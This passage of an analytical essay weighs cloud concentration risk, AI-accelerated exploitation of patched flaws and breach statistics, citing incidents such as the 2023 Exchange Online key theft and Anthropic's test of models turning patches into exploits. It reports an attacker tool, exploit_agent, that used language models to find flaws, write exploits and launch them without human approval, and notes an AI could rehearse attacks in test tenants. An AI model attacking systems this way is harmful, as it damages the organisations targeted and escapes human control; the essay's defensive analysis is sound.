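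Organisations can run Microsoft's mail software on their own machines, as Exchange Server, or use Exchange Online, which Microsoft hosts, and this allows a rough comparison. In early 2021 attackers used several zero-days in Exchange Server. Microsoft published patches on 2 March, and Krebs on Security reported three days later that attackers had broken into at least 30,000 American organisations. The flaws did not affect Exchange Online. In 2023 attackers got into Exchange Online and read the mail of 22 organisations. Two incidents are too few to give a rate, and the 2023 attackers could have taken far more than they did.

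### Four failures

The table compares that intrusion with two flaws that researchers found first and one outage that had no attacker.

| | Within reach | Known to have been taken | Time to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB, 2021 | Databases of several thousand Microsoft customers | Keys that the researchers copied to prove the flaw | Two days after the report |
| Stolen signing key, 2023 | Essentially any Exchange Online mailbox | Mail of 22 organisations and about 500 people | Eight days after the report |
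| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Almost every tenant | Nothing, as far as Microsoft could tell | Three days after the report |
| AWS outage, 2025 | No data, but many services in one region failed | Nothing | 14.5 hours after it began |

Wiz's *ChaosDB* describes how the company's researchers gained full access to read, change and delete customers' data in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service. The flaw was in a feature for displaying data, which Microsoft had switched on for every Cosmos DB database that February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Azure security flaw left thousands of cloud databases vulnerable to hackers*.

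Microsoft turned the feature off within 48 hours, but the flaw had also exposed long-lasting access keys. IT Pro's *Microsoft Azure flaw exposed 'thousands' of customer databases* reports that Microsoft apparently could not change these keys itself and had to ask customers to do it. Part of the fix therefore still depended on customers acting, as it does with ordinary patching, though on a smaller scale. A thief who had copied a key before August could have kept using it against any customer who ignored the request. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021) also advised customers to review past activity for signs of earlier break-ins.

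### A key to everyone's mail

The 2023 attackers had a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, so they could issue themselves valid tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese government. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage.

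Exchange Online should have rejected tokens for business mail that were signed with a consumer key, but it accepted them because Microsoft had begun listing consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that distinguished them. This logic flaw, combined with the stolen key, could give access to nearly every mailbox on the service. Microsoft considered 46 explanations for the theft, including that the attackers had used a quantum computer, but it still did not know how they had got the key when the Board reported nine months later.

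A customer, the US State Department, discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. By the time it went off in mid-June, the attackers had been reading mail for about a month. They took some 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Almost as soon as Microsoft disabled the key, it saw the attackers go back to attacking the customer's part, by trying to trick victims into giving up their passwords.

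The group could have read almost anyone's mail on the service but chose a few hundred people, many of them involved in relations between the United States and China. Spies have good reason to limit their targets, because each extra mailbox raises the chance of being noticed. An attacker who wanted to cause as much disruption as possible would have targeted more people.

### Nearly every tenant

Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, describes a flaw he found in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. An old interface did not properly check which tenant a certain kind of internal token came from. With a token from his own test tenant, he could have acted as the most powerful administrator in almost any other tenant, and from there reached its mail, files and rented machines. He estimates that an attacker could have gathered within minutes what was needed to compromise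 most of the world's tenants.

In a country where more than half of companies and government bodies relied on Entra ID, the flaw might have met the conditions on share, time and cost in the earlier test for "broadly penetrable". The degree of control is less certain, because a tenant administrator does not necessarily control every machine in the office.

Keeping control for the week that the test requires would also have been harder than gaining it. Reading the directory through this interface left no record for the customer, but creating accounts or changing permissions usually did. Those records would have looked like a real administrator's ordinary work to defenders who did not know what to look for. Someone in a few thousand tenants might still have investigated, and Microsoft could then have fixed the flaw for everyone, as it did three days after Mollema's report.

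Microsoft found no sign in its own monitoring that anyone had exploited the flaw, but customers had little means of checking this themselves. The company wrote in its notice that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". SecurityWeek objects that this wording hid how serious the flaw was, since a hostile state that found it first could have done immense harm worldwide.

Attackers cannot run their own copy of a hosted service, but they can still practise against it, because anyone can open a tenant and experiment there. Mollema did all his testing in his own tenants, and Microsoft believes that the 2023 attackers also used test tenants to work out how to get around its protections. An AI system could do the same, although it would have to work at the speed of the live service and might attract the provider's attention.

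### Half a day without Northern Virginia

On the night of 19 October 2025, one copy of an automated AWS program applied an outdated list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, and a second copy then deleted that list. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this left DynamoDB without an address in the company's Northern Virginia region, so nothing could connect to it there.

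Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but the control plane, which relied on DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers, then had so many servers to check at once that it could not make progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy, but customers who tried to start new ones got errors for much of the day. The identity service failed too. For about an hour and a half, users of the Redshift database in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift looked up their details in Northern Virginia.

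Downdetector received more than 11 million reports of problems at over 2,500 companies during an Amazon cloud outage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Cloud Outage Takes Down Many Online Services Around the World*. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) gives a later count of more than 17 million. These figures measure how many people depended on the affected region, but they are little evidence of how hard it would be to attack. An attacker who took over the control plane could do more harm than the outage did, because a working control plane can also shut down or delete machines that are running normally.

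### Fewer break-ins and a worse disaster

The average number of break-ins can fall while the worst case gets worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 companies run their own servers, and each has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year. If they move to a cloud, each company's yearly chance of a break-in through its own mistakes is only 2%, but a failure by the provider exposes every customer. The yearly chance of such a failure is 0.5% for a large provider and 2% for a small one, which has a weaker security team.

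| Where the companies run their systems | Companies compromised in an average year | Companies exposed if one provider fails | Chance that at least one provider fails in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own servers | 50 | – | – |
| 50 small providers | 40 | 20 | 64% |
| 3 large providers | 25 | 333 | 1.5% |
| 1 very large provider | 25 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

Moving to the large providers halves the average number of break-ins. In most years only about twenty companies are broken into, but occasionally hundreds are at once. The first row understates the risk of separate servers, because their owners often run the same software, as the attacks on Exchange Server showed.

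The improvement in the average depends on the assumed 0.5% yearly chance that a provider fails, and nobody knows the true figure. If it were above about 3%, the companies would be better off on their own servers even on average. AWS, Microsoft and Google have together operated for about 45 years, counting each from 2011, and no attacker is known to have taken over most of a provider's customers. That record doesn't rule out a chance above 3%, because even at 6.5% a year, 45 years without such a takeover would happen about 5% of the time.

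In 2023 attackers gained a way into nearly every mailbox on Exchange Online, and their own aims were the main limit on the damage. Concentration probably lowers the average chance of compromise, because a large provider can quickly fix a flaw for all its customers at once and has a strong security team. The evidence that concentration makes the worst case worse is stronger, because the 2023 key and the 2025 flaw each exposed almost every customer of a very large service.

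Providers could limit the worst case by dividing their customers into compartments. Microsoft's separate clouds for some governments have their own signing keys, so Mollema thinks his attack probably could not have crossed into them from the public cloud. He also thinks the same flaw probably existed inside them. Separate keys limit the damage from a stolen key, but an attacker with an account in each compartment could still exploit a flaw that all the compartments share.

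### Flaws without numbers

The public record of vulnerabilities is a poor guide to how secure large clouds are. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers do not always request a CVE for a flaw when customers have nothing to install. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts see the same practice with flaws found by AI. A search of CVE records could therefore make clouds look safer than they are, and the error may grow as providers use AI to repair more of their own code.

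Microsoft requested a CVE for the Entra flaw seven weeks after repairing it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10 and labels it "exclusively-hosted-service". If every provider used that label, researchers could at least count such flaws. To estimate the worst case, they would also need to know how many customers each flaw exposed, for how long, and whether the provider's logs would have revealed an attack. AWS already promises a public summary of the scope and causes of every major outage, and keeps it online for at least five years. A similar summary of each cross-tenant flaw would supply most of the missing information.

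Measuring the average would require comparing break-in rates for companies of similar size and wealth, some in large clouds and some on their own servers. Cyber insurers may have such data, but it would omit intrusions that nobody detected. Such intrusions are one reason the Board wants providers to include adequate logs in their basic service at no extra charge.

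## Whether defenders can patch faster than attackers exploit

When a cloud provider fixes its own service, every customer gets the fix at once. Most other software runs on machines its maker doesn't own, so the maker can only publish a patch and wait for the owners to install it.

### Five steps to a repair

Suppose a researcher finds the missing length check in Fenwick's login service before any criminal does. Fenwick's engineers still have to verify the report, then write and release a patch. Thirty thousand customers then have to install it, and each server stays vulnerable until its owner does.

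AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. A model may find the flaw, verify it and draft a fix within an hour. Fenwick will still want to test the patch on the many kinds of server its customers use, and the hospital will still wait for a weekend when it can switch its server off.

Installing patches slowly used to matter less because attackers were slow too. The 2017 WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days.

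### What a patch gives away

Fenwick's patch might change a single line:

```diff
 char name[64];
-for (int i = 0; input[i] != '\0'; i++)
+for (int i = 0; i < 64 && input[i] != '\0'; i++)
     name[i] = input[i];
```

The line marked with a minus sign is the old version, and the line marked with a plus sign is the new one. Anyone who compares them can see that the old program did not stop after 64 characters. If Fenwick keeps its source code secret, attackers can still compare the old and new binary code with tools that turn both back into something like source code and list the functions that changed.

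A model looking for a zero-day in curl may have to read 185,000 lines without knowing whether they contain anything useful. For an n-day, it mainly has to read the code before and after the patch and the developer's notes on what changed. According to the Hindustan Times (2026), this is why Google thinks AI helps attackers more with n-days than with zero-days. The attacker can also test an input on both versions. If the input crashes only the old one, it has almost certainly reached the right flaw.

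Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how well models do this. They gave each model the changes from real security patches and let it try three times per patch. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Source code | Available | Not available |
| First crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patches that led to a crash | 14 | 18 |
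| Patches that led to a working exploit | 8 | 8 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about twelve hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in model fees. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model that the team tested with its safeguards off, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

Firefox fixes appear in its public source code before Mozilla releases them to users, with a median gap of 19 days for the patches in the test. An attacker with Mythos could therefore have had some exploits ready more than two weeks before users could install the fix. Firefox should otherwise be a hard target for this kind of attack, because it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly small releases.

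The tests left out some of an attacker's work. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox. Xiao and colleagues also told the models which changes were security fixes, whereas someone watching Mozilla's code would have to pick them out from ordinary changes. All the Windows flaws could be exploited only by an attacker already running code on the machine. Even so, the models did the part of the work that used to require scarce experts.

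### Attacks within four days

Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) describes two flaws in PaperCut, a program that offices use to manage printers. Together, the flaws let an outsider run code on a PaperCut server without a password. They became public in August 2026. The Hindustan Times reports that researchers used AI to write working exploits in less than a day. By the fourth day, an attacker was using the flaws against hundreds of organisations, and had probably used AI to help write the exploit and choose targets.

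Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026) reports that in November Google described a program called exploit_agent, which its analysts had found on a server that the operator had left open to the internet. The program used several language models to compare popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. It looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it against sites that still had the old version, all without human approval. Google says it had not seen attackers automate the whole sequence before.

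It is harder to tell how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from simpler attacks. Google says such tools produce a lot of traffic, which makes them easier to catch, and their models sometimes invent targets. After the PHP patches in October, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online, and defenders wasted time checking them.

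When defenders use AI to find flaws, they can also give attackers something to exploit. An AI agent built by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Help Net Security reports that Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of the disclosure and five more within a week. If Hacktron had not looked, attackers might never have used this flaw against BeyondTrust's customers, or a criminal with a similar tool might have found it a month later. Rescorla raised this problem in an old paper titled "Is finding security holes a good idea?" The case for finding them gets stronger as criminals get better at finding them too, but it also depends on customers installing the patch.

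### More attacks and a tiny share

Google recorded 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). But attackers had been seen using only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

These figures are compatible because disclosures also grew, from 5,045 new CVEs in January to 10,740 in August. If disclosures double while exploited flaws rise by 70%, the exploited share falls. That share would be small in any case, because many CVEs affect rarely used programs or can only cause a crash, and an attacker who has one good way into a company doesn't need ten more. The share is therefore a poor guide to what matters to defenders, which is how many flaws attackers use, how many machines those flaws expose and how soon the attacks begin.

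Zero-days account for part of the rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, even if the maker already knew about it. By this definition, zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. August had 22, and without it the 2026 average would be between 9 and 10, so it is too early to call the increase a trend. Subtracting zero-days from all exploited flaws leaves about 2.5 a month in 2025 and about 7 in 2026, which fits Google's view that most of the growth comes from n-days.

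Not all of this is due to the models of 2026. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers were confirmed to have used had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. Google has also reported what it believes is the first zero-day exploit that an attacker developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the attacker planned to use it widely, but that the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

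Other organisations get quite different percentages, as the table shows. The two figures marked "about" in the rows for Google and VulnCheck's first half-year are calculated from the published shares.

| Count | Exploited | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January to August 2026 | 141 | About 61,000 CVEs | 0.23% |
| US government's list, to early November | 217 | Some 95,000 CVEs | 0.23% |
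| VulnCheck, January to June | 495 | About 35,000 CVEs | 1.4% |
| VulnCheck, to mid-November | 1,363 | 100,000 CVEs | 1.4% |
| VulnCheck, flaws found with AI, to June | 14 | 1,061 flaws | 1.3% |

The US list comes from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. VulnCheck's list is broader, and its half-year figure of 495 includes older flaws that attackers began using in 2026. A third of the 495 were in systems for managing websites, many of them in small add-ons for WordPress. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on decoy servers it runs. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list, so a flaw's absence from that list is weak evidence that nobody is using it.

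Garrity (2026) concludes from VulnCheck's data in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that warnings about AI went further than the evidence supported. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found by AI than other flaws. They exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, although there were far more CVEs. However, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The increase in CVEs may partly explain this, because when there are many more new flaws, the ones attackers exploit will tend to be newer.

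His conclusion may already be out of date. VulnCheck had counted 495 exploited flaws by the end of June, or about 80 a month. CNA (2026) reports that VulnCheck's count for the year had reached 1,363 by mid-November. If the two counts are comparable, attackers began exploiting at least 190 additional flaws each month after June, more than twice the earlier pace. VulnCheck may have added sources or learned late about older attacks, so the actual increase could be smaller.

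### Schneier's condition

Schneier thinks AI will favour defence if patches reach users quickly. The sooner an attacker has an exploit, the sooner patches have to arrive. Suppose that 3,000 of Fenwick's 30,000 customers never install the patch, and that in each period half of the others who still lack it install it. The table shows how many servers are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready.

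| Exploit ready after | Half install each week | Half install each day | Half install every six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 4,700 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Four days | 21,200 | 4,700 | 3,000 |
| One day | 27,500 | 16,500 | 4,700 |
| One hour | 29,900 | 29,200 | 27,100 |

When exploits took a month to develop, customers who patched at the weekly rate were mostly safe. If attackers need only four days, as with PaperCut, the same customers leave 21,200 servers exposed. Fenwick could bring that number back down to 4,700 by persuading them to patch seven times as fast. But if the exploit is ready in an hour, even customers who patch every six hours are nearly all exposed, and faster installation can't help much. Attackers still have to find the servers and break into them one after another, which gives defenders some extra time, though perhaps not much if AI does that work too.

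Measured delays are mostly closer to the left-hand column. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and does not force them to restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues think that is relatively fast. A British government survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are using, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026).

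Governments are asking for much faster patching. CISA now tells US agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. India's cybersecurity agency recommends patching within 12 hours, where feasible, when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in internet-facing systems.

Faster patching also doesn't help against flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day the CVE was published. Against these attacks, and against exploits that appear within an hour of a patch, defenders have to rely on barriers around the program or on having fewer flaws to begin with.

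So Schneier's condition roughly holds for cloud services and is achievable for browsers, but it doesn't hold for most software that companies install themselves. I think this last case is the best evidence for the fifth premise, that defenders do not close the flaws first. Defenders may well find most flaws before attackers do and still leave them open for weeks after everyone can read the fix.

### Head starts

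One way to help defenders is to let them use new models first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Glasswing as an effort to secure the world's most critical software. OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, combines the company's GPT models with a security tool to make flaws easier to verify and repair, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*.

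A head start helps most when the company that finds a flaw also runs the software, because it can install the fix before telling anyone. It helps less when thousands of customers have to install the fix themselves. Once the patch is out, attackers can use whatever model they have to work out the flaw from it, which is easier than finding the flaw without the patch. If Fenwick uses Mythos to find and patch forty flaws in one month, attackers can use those patches to look for the same flaws on every server that hasn't installed them.

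Releasing the forty patches is still probably better than leaving the flaws alone. The patches protect every customer who installs them, and attackers with a model like Mythos could eventually find the same flaws without them. Writing for Google Cloud, deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects a "critical window of risk" before code becomes harder to exploit than ever because AI helps write it.

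The US government has tried to speed up the earlier steps. In July, the White House announced a clearing house called Gold Eagle, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. It collects reports of AI-discovered flaws, checks them, removes duplicates, and passes the valid ones to CISA's existing system for notifying software makers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). This should help maintainers who receive duplicate reports.

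Security specialists told TechTarget that Gold Eagle could make matters worse if it passed on unchecked reports. One added that a central store of unpatched flaws would be an inviting target for foreign spies. Even if Gold Eagle works perfectly, it mostly shortens the time before a patch comes out, and a hospital would still have to find a weekend to install it.

### More than a thousand fixes a month

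Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. It fixed 63 flaws in November 2025 and 1,235 in November 2026, according to IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. In October 2026 it fixed 1,411, more than in all of 2025. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093 for November, apparently because it leaves out the 142 fixes for the Edge browser.

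Microsoft credits AI for finding so many flaws. The figures are impressive as a measure of defenders' success at finding and fixing flaws, but they mostly mean extra work and risk for the people who install the patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) cites a survey in which 22% of British heads of security had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday.

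Companies install fewer updates than the number of fixes suggests, because Microsoft delivers most Windows fixes in one package. But a bigger package is more likely to break something. Suppose each fix has a 0.1% chance of causing a problem on a company's computers. A package of 60 fixes then has a 6% chance of causing one, and a package of 600 has a 45% chance. The company can't leave out the bad fix and install the rest, because they come together. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) explains that security teams often test updates first to check that they don't interfere with other software, and the growing volume makes that harder.

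Companies that install patches without testing them may cause their own outages. In November 2026, after a series of disruptions to banking, travel and office work, experts and US officials told CNA that hurried patching was probably a major factor, although the causes remained unclear. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". Yuval Itzchakov, whose company A Security sells automated attack testing, said emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike file did damage in much the same way, although it was not a patch. It reached millions of machines before anyone noticed the mistake.

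A company therefore has to weigh the risk of being attacked while it takes three days to test a patch against the risk that installing the patch at once will stop its own tills. Sometimes a workaround can make waiting safer. In June, for example, Microsoft published a setting that protected Windows web servers from one flaw while their owners tested the patch, as Help Net Security's *Record Microsoft Patch Tuesday, fresh zero-day* (2026) reports.

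A company can also install the most urgent patches first. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs on Security that only 26 of the more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft had fixed had joined CISA's list by October, and advised companies to start with those. That is more sensible than treating all 4,000 alike, but a flaw joins the list only after somebody has noticed an attack. By then, an attacker as fast as the one who used PaperCut may have reached hundreds of organisations.

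Microsoft's forecasts of which flaws attackers will use are not reliable. In June it rated a flaw in the way Windows handles network traffic as less likely to be exploited. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative disagreed, saying that "every researcher and bug shop on the planet is reversing this patch". Of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test, Microsoft had put 14 in its two lowest categories for likelihood of exploitation. Mythos caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and took full control of the machine through one rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

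AI can also write fixes, but less dependably than it finds flaws. In one test, only 26% of AI-written patches fully fixed the flaw without side effects. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge seemed to do much better, producing working patches for 80% of the planted flaws they found. However, a patch can block the input that triggers a flaw and still leave another way to reach it. A partial fix may be worse than a delay, because it shows attackers where the flaw is while owners who have installed it think they are safe. Human review catches some of these mistakes, but it brings back the delay that AI was supposed to remove.

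### Organisations that patch late or never

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. They think most companies are closer to this than to Google. In the British survey, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

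Faster patches do not protect systems that defenders overlook, as happened at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications. Its staff began patching straight away and within days thought they had finished, but they had missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and copied records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice them. It relied on employees to remember which software versions each program used, although an audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching.

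Murphy and Stone argue that neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble for such organisations, since there are far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers. Suppose an attack on a small firm earns a gang $5,000 on average but takes 100 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour. The gang would lose $5,000, so it leaves the firm alone, however old the firm's software is. If AI could do the same work for $500, the gang would make $4,500, and the firm would become a target even if its own security stayed the same.

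They expect these firms to spend more on security, but mostly after an attack has hurt them. Switching to vendor-hosted software would spare small firms some of the patching, but they would still have to maintain their routers, laptops and other on-site equipment.

### Machines without a patch to install

Some of that equipment will never catch up on patches. Industrial controllers and medical devices often run continuously for years, and their owners can update the software only during a maintenance period, after the manufacturer supplies a new version. Xiao and colleagues expect these devices to become more exposed as the cost of turning each patch into an exploit falls.

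Other devices stay in use after their makers stop issuing patches, so their owners have no fix to install. In October 2026 a cyberattack disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Danfoss, which makes the controllers and has a reason to point to their age, said that most of the ones that failed were older models that no longer received patches.

Patches for new products can make old ones easier to attack. Suppose Fenwick repairs the length check in version 9 but no longer supports version 6, which contains the same code. Anyone who compares the patched release with the one before it can learn about the flaw, which will remain in version 6 for as long as people use it. AI will let defenders find and repair more flaws in current products, and those patches will create more permanent n-days in old products.

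Makers can delay this by supporting old versions for longer. Microsoft meant to end free updates for Windows 10 in October 2025 but has extended them twice, to October 2027. When Apple fixed several flaws in its phone software in November, it also fixed an older version. Lee Neely of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, advises organisations to set a date for replacing devices that cannot run the current version.

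Replacing a phone is a matter of money, but replacing a controller may mean stopping a factory, so owners often disconnect the old controller from the internet or put a newer device in front of it to filter what reaches it. Those newer devices have flaws too. Of the flaws added to CISA's list in 2026, 44% were in either devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, or tools for managing other computers, according to Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti. He told Krebs on Security that patching these flaws was not enough and that organisations also had to limit what an attacker could reach.

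## How real breaches begin

If so many owners leave machines unpatched for weeks, attackers may already have more open flaws than they can use. The sixth premise assumes instead that a shortage of known flaws holds them back. Records of past break-ins offer a test of that assumption, because they show how often intruders needed a flaw at all.

Suppose an intruder is reading files on Fenwick's own network. She may have exploited a flaw like the missing length check. She could also have bought an employee's password, tricked him into typing it on a fake login page, phoned the help desk pretending to be him, or found a backup left open to the internet. The open backup is a misconfiguration, which is a vulnerability in the broad sense, but breach statistics usually count misconfigurations separately from software flaws.

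### Two collections of break-ins

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, an American telecoms company, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. It counts a case as a breach only if somebody confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person, so it leaves out attacks that only knock a website offline.

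*M-Trends 2026* (2026), by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's own investigations in 2025. It gives percentages only for cases in which Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in. The table compares the two companies' findings on initial entry.

| First step | Verizon, 2025 edition | Verizon, 2026 edition | Mandiant, 2024 cases | Mandiant, 2025 cases |
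|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 20% | 31% | 33% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 22% | 13% | 16% | 9% |
| Phishing (for Mandiant, by email only) | 16% | 16% | 14% | 6% |
| Deception in a live conversation (for Mandiant, by voice only) | Not counted | 6% | – | 11% |

Credentials are passwords and anything else that proves who a user is. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), they had never before lost first place in the report's 19 years. Part of their fall comes from Verizon now counting live deception as a separate first step. Without that change, credentials would have been at 16%.

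Verizon's share for exploited flaws has doubled in two editions, from about 15% in 2024, but Mandiant's shows no trend. It was 32% in 2022, 38% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 32% in 2025. The biggest change in Mandiant's cases was in email phishing, which fell from 22% to 6% over the same four years as phone calls partly replaced it.

### Why the figures differ

Organisations hire Mandiant when they have a serious intrusion and can afford outside experts, so its cases probably include more large companies and more espionage than a random sample would. Verizon's sample is broader but changes from year to year. For the 2026 edition, Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on major extortion and espionage campaigns. Such a campaign can breach hundreds of victims through a single flaw in a popular product, so some of the jump from 20% to 31% may come from this change in collection.

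The figures also depend on which step of a breach investigators count. Verizon finds stolen credentials in 39% of breaches when it counts every step rather than only the first. In about a quarter of breaches, then, the intruder got in some other way and used credentials later. Exploited flaws appear in 32% of breaches, barely more than when counting only the first step. Intruders seem to use flaws mostly to get in and credentials to move around inside.

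Mandiant records stolen credentials as the first step when the earliest sign of a breach is an intruder logging in with a valid account. Some of those passwords may have come from an earlier phishing email or an exploited flaw that left no trace. Another 10% of its cases began with a "prior compromise", in which one group broke in and passed the access to another. That category doesn't identify how the first group got in.

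Misconfiguration is the hardest cause to compare. Verizon leaves employees' mistakes out of the first-step figures and reports them separately, at just under 9% of all breaches. That figure includes lost laptops and letters sent to the wrong person as well as databases left open to the internet. Mandiant counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE, so its 32% excludes intruders who enter through an open database.

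The kind of target affects the figures even more than the counting rules do. Exploits were the first step in only 6% of Mandiant's cloud cases, behind voice phishing at 23% and stolen credentials at 16%. This fits the earlier point that cloud break-ins usually result from failures on the customer's side.

### Old flaws and new ones

A third of break-ins begin with a flaw, but the share that need a new one is probably smaller. Verizon's review of 2025 cites an analysis in which attackers had used 29% of known exploited vulnerabilities before anyone disclosed them, and the rest only afterward. VulnCheck's figure for early 2026 was similar, with 23% exploited on or before the day of publication.

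These are shares of flaws, and the share of break-ins could be quite different, because one zero-day can be used against hundreds of victims. The three flaws Mandiant encountered most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days when attackers began using them. Even so, many of the attackers started late. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch in April, and Mandiant's colleagues at Google saw six more start afterwards.

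Old flaws also stay useful to attackers for a long time. Verizon examined 991 flaws on CISA's list that attackers had tried to use in the past year. Attackers targeted nearly half of them almost every day, and 80% of that half had received their CVE before 2024.

Organisations leave many of these flaws open. Across more than 13,000 organisations, the median one had 16 flaws from CISA's list to repair in 2025, and organisations completely repaired only 26% of the cases that scanners found. At that rate, about 12 of the 16 would remain open on at least some machines. Outsiders can't reach many of those machines, and some flaws are useful only to an intruder who is already inside, but an outsider needs only one reachable flaw that allows entry.

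### What a way in costs

Criminals called initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access. Their prices indicate how scarce such access is. Verizon found that access through an ordinary user's account typically sold for about $700, and through an administrator's account for about $1,300. The BI.ZONE survey described earlier found that the price of a zero-day in corporate equipment started at $50,000 on the criminal market.

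Compare $700 with what a gang can earn from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The median ransom paid in 2025 was $139,875, and 31% of victims paid in one of Verizon's samples. If the median stood in for the average, an attack would bring in

0.31 × $139,875 ≈ $43,000,

or about 60 times the price of the access. Verizon has a second, much lower estimate, in which a typical gang collects from only about 9% of the victims it names publicly. That would still bring in nearly $12,600, or 18 times the price.

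If gangs were mainly short of access, they would presumably bid up its price until it took a much larger share of the proceeds. They don't, which suggests that most of their expense comes later, in exploring the network, gaining administrator rights, finding the backups and negotiating. Some offers are also cheap because they are worthless or because the victim is too small to pay a large ransom, so the ratio exaggerates the profit on a typical purchase.

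### More flaws might change little

In both collections, about two thirds of intruders got in without exploiting a flaw as their first step, and many of the rest used a flaw that was already public. One reassuring conclusion is that an AI system that found thousands of new flaws would be adding to a supply that criminals have not used up.

This describes ordinary crime better than it predicts future break-ins. If break-ins that start with a flaw, which Verizon puts at 31% of the total, tripled while all others stayed the same, there would be 62% more break-ins overall. A new flaw matters most where the other ways in are closed. A company with careful staff, well-protected accounts and prompt patching may be able to keep out a gang with a $700 budget but not an attacker who has a zero-day in its firewall. The sixth premise may well be true for attacks on such targets, and for anyone who wants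 to enter thousands of networks before a patch exists.

Both collections also end in 2025, before Mythos had searched anybody's code, so they cannot show what criminals do when new flaws become as easy to obtain as old ones.

### The shortage of skilled people

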